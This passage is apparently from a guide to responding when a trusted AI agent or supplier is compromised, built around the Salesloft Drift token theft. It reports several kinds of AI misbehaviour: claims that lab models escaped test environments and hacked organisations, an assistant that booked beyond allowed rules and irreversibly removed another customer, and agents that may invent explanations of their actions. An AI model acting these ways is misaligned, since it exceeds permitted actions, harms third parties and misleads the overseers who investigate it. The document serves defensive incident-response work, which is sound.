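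The company can test its auditors most directly by putting seeded actions among those they receive, as it already does with its reviewers. It can also have a second auditor repeat five of the 100 audits each week from the original records, without seeing the first auditor's conclusions. If the second auditor often finds things the first one missed, the company should retrain its auditors or give them more time before it buys more audits. Having auditors swap pathways every few months would provide a similar check, because a newcomer has to ask about things the previous auditor had come to accept.

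## Responding when a trusted agent or supplier is compromised

An auditor, a customer or a supplier may one day tell the example company that somebody else has been using one of its agents. The company's response in the next few hours affects how much more it loses and whether it can work out what happened. The theft of data through Salesloft Drift in August 2025 put hundreds of the supplier's customers in this position at about the same time.

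### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot for marketing that Salesloft, a maker of sales software, acquired in 2024. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to their other systems to track their dealings with customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they store customer records and support cases. For each connection, Drift held an access token, a digital key that let it use the company's account without logging in again.

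From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. CyberScoop quotes Salesloft as saying that the intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took Drift customers' tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from August 8 until at least August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Researchers expected further attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

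The attackers took over the standing access that companies had given Drift. They did not need to fool its AI model, so a chatbot that resisted every planted instruction would not have stopped them. Each company had approved the connection once, and after that a request with a valid token looked like normal Drift activity.

Salesloft announced on August 20 that it had detected a security issue in Drift, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Says Support Case Data Compromised by Breach of Salesloft’s Drift*. That day, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

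Salesloft initially indicated that the attack had not affected companies that didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. But on August 28, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, and the researchers advised companies to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A company that relied on the earlier statement could have left its other tokens working for eight more days.

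Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the attack affected them (later report in The Hacker News, 2025). The true number of victims is probably between these figures, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have said so publicly.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, was one of the roughly 22 victims that spoke publicly. It learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23, six days after the intruder finished copying its data. The data included support cases, and Cloudflare (2025) warned that customers might have put access tokens in them. The Record reports that Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own tokens, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

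Elastic, another software company, received no notice that the attack had affected it. It investigated anyway because it used Drift, and found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the email connection had exposed one account.

### The order of response

The example company should first disable the pathway. It should then replace every credential the pathway could reach, preserve the records, find the earliest harmful action and warn others who rely on the same supplier. Cloudflare followed a similar order. According to CyberInsider, the company disabled the connection, replaced credentials, investigated and notified customers.

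The company should first cut off the compromised agent's or supplier's access, because the damage can continue while it takes the other steps. It should do this at the service that carries out the actions, such as the bank or the email system, because switching off the agent may not be enough. In the Drift case, anyone holding a stolen token could have kept using it with the chatbot turned off.

The company should next replace all the affected credentials at the same time. An intruder who still has one working key may be able to use it to steal the replacements, and Trivy's attackers got back in because the replacement was incomplete. The company should replace the agent's own credentials and any passwords or keys in text the agent could read. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends cataloguing an AI system's machine accounts, keys and tokens before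 anything goes wrong. After replacing the credentials, the company should try the old ones to confirm that they fail.

Replacing keys doesn't remove every way an attacker could get back in. The intruder at Salesloft had added a guest user, who might have kept access after everyone else changed their passwords. A company responding to a compromise should also look for new accounts, scheduled jobs, "don't ask again" rules and notes in the agent's memory.

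Preserving records means copying them to storage that the agent can't change and suspending any automatic deletion. The Drift intruder deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could still check what data the intruder had taken. One person can copy the records while another replaces credentials. Neither should wipe the agent's machine, because it may hold the only copy of the text that misled the agent.

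The earliest harmful action determines which backup is safe to restore and whom the company has to tell. Finding it can take weeks, so the company should send a short warning to its supplier and other affected parties before the search ends. The warning should distinguish what the company has ruled out from what it has not yet checked. Salesloft's early statement about who was safe would have done less harm if it had made that distinction.

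### Government guidance from 2026

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advised organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise. They recommended keeping earlier versions of an agent's configuration so that an organisation can restore one known to work, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of their invented scenarios, which resembles Drift, an attacker acts under a trusted agent's identity, and the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection. In separate advice that New Business reprinted, Britain's cybersecurity agency said response plans should cover agents' failures, misuse and loss of control.

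The most detailed guidance on incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but says they may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

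Its central definition mostly excludes attacks through a trusted agent. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, so a footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. For ordinary cyberattacks, the agencies refer readers to existing standards such as NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). But a company often can't tell in the first hour whether an agent was hijacked or went wrong by itself, so it needs one plan that works for both.

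The practices also list collecting evidence before shutting down unwanted activity, and Hale (2026) describes them in that order in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's preferred term for AI.) A few more minutes of observation may do no harm when a laboratory is watching a model in a sealed environment, but they could be expensive for a company whose agent can make payments. The agencies say that organisations should apply the practices throughout an incident, so they need not be followed strictly in numbered order. Cutting off the agent's access while leaving its machine intact stops the harm and keeps most of the evidence.

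According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarting, but the person on call still has to be able to stop an agent while acting alone. Speed matters more now that attackers use agents too. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a November 30 alert, reports numerous US incidents in which intruders used AI agents to work faster and on a larger scale.

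The May and October documents both recommend practicing the response. The company could run a drill in which it revokes all of one agent's credentials and times how long the last one takes to stop working.

### Searching back through unreviewed actions

Suppose the supplier of the example company's customer service agent reports that an intruder had access for six weeks. In that time, the agent sent 5,400 emails and looked up customer records 10,800 times. Nobody reviewed most of these actions.

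The search should begin with actions that the company can't undo. These may already be harming people outside the company, who may still be able to limit the harm if they are told quickly. In an Australian case from August 2026, which involved no attacker, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agent could not reverse this (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Reversible changes are less urgent because the company can restore an earlier version.

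Responders should review the customer service agent's emails before its other actions. Software can compare all 5,400 recipients with the addresses on record. If 300 emails went to other addresses, people should read all 300, which would cost $3,000 at $10 each.

The company can then sample 50 lookups from each week. If all 300 are clean and auditors recognise 80% of bad lookups, there could still be up to about 135 bad ones among the 10,800, by the rule of three. A clean sample is therefore a reason to lower the priority of the remaining lookups, but not to tell customers that nobody touched their records.

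If the sample contains even one harmful lookup, the company should stop relying on it. For example, if the agent opened the record of a customer who had not written in during the fourth week, software can search all six weeks for lookups with no matching message, and people can examine each one. They should also read the rest of any session that contains a harmful action and check what else went to the same outside address.

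The company should also move the start date back if the evidence suggests the intruder may have arrived earlier. For example, if the earliest suspicious lookup falls on the first day of the six weeks, the search should cover the previous six weeks as well. At Salesloft, the intruder had access to the GitHub account five months before the first known theft of customers' data.

### What thin records can't show

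If the log lists each customer whose record the agent opened, the company might find 90 suspicious lookups and notify 90 people. If the log shows only that the agent opened "a customer record", the intruder could have read any customer's record, so a company with 40,000 customers would have to treat all 40,000 as exposed.

If the text that the agent read wasn't recorded, investigators may also be unable to tell whether a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake caused its actions. Running the agent again won't settle the question because, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, agents can act differently even when their prompts appear identical. Asking the agent to explain itself won't settle it either, since it may make up a plausible reason.

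If a company keeps logs for only 30 days, it can't use them to date an intrusion that began five months ago. It then doesn't know which backups predate the attack, and may have to rebuild the system from sources it can verify. Better logging afterwards will help with later incidents, but it can't recover the missing records.

### Restoring trust

After the incident, the agent should return with low permissions, as a new one would. Its old record counts only if the company knows what went wrong and has removed the cause. How much it counts depends on that cause:

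| Cause | What has to happen first | What the old record is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the agent's token | The old token fails when tested, and the route to it is closed | Good evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes |
| The agent followed planted instructions | The route is closed, and the agent passes seeded tests with similar text | Evidence about mistakes, but not about hostile text |
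| The supplier was a patient impostor | The company replaces the supplier | Nothing |
| Unknown | The company treats the agent as new | Nothing |

Even in the best case, the old record does not move a pathway out of the examined tier.

Salesforce restored its connections with Salesloft's other products on September 7 but kept Drift disabled "until further notice", according to Salesforce Ben. While Drift was offline, Salesloft replaced its own and its customers' credentials, improved its logging, shortened login sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges. It also asked Mandiant, the security firm investigating the attack, to verify the separation between Drift and Salesloft's other systems, according to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*.

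Treating the products separately was sensible if the separation between them held. But CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, so a customer reconnecting one of the other products at that point had good reason to give it less access than before.

At the example company, people might at first approve each of the customer service agent's 900 weekly emails, at a cost of $4,500 a week. Managers will soon want to end this. They should do so only once the cause has been fixed and the tests have passed, because a set date could arrive before anyone had found the cause. The company can then raise the limits in steps.

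### Withdrawing too much

A company can also overreact by withdrawing a useful agent everywhere after one incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't establish the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of their systems than they need to. Saul advises working out beforehand what the company can isolate without stopping its business, and what it would lose by doing nothing.

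One incident is weak evidence about how often attacks will succeed. If successful attacks come at random, one in a year is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. But the incident does prove that attackers had a way in, so the company should withdraw everything exposed to the same route. If a thief stole one agent's token, other agents with separate tokens may be safe, but if the model followed instructions planted in text, every copy that reads outsiders' text may have the same weakness. Salesforce had good reason to disable Drift for everyone, including customers with no sign of theft, because the intruder had reached the place where Drift kept its customers' tokens.

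When the scope of a compromise is uncertain, the company can compare costs. Suppose that without the customer service agent, staff would write all 900 weekly replies at $10 each, or $9,000. Letting the agent draft them for people to approve would cost $4,500, saving $4,500 a week. But if the compromise has spread further, the company could still lose $50,000. Keeping the agent in this limited role is therefore cheaper only while the chance of that loss is below 9% a week.

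In the first days after an incident, the company may be unable to put the chance that low, so a full withdrawal is reasonable. Once it has replaced the credentials and checked the irreversible actions, it should redo the calculation. If the agent stays off because nobody has reviewed the decision, that costs the company $4,500 a week for no known benefit.
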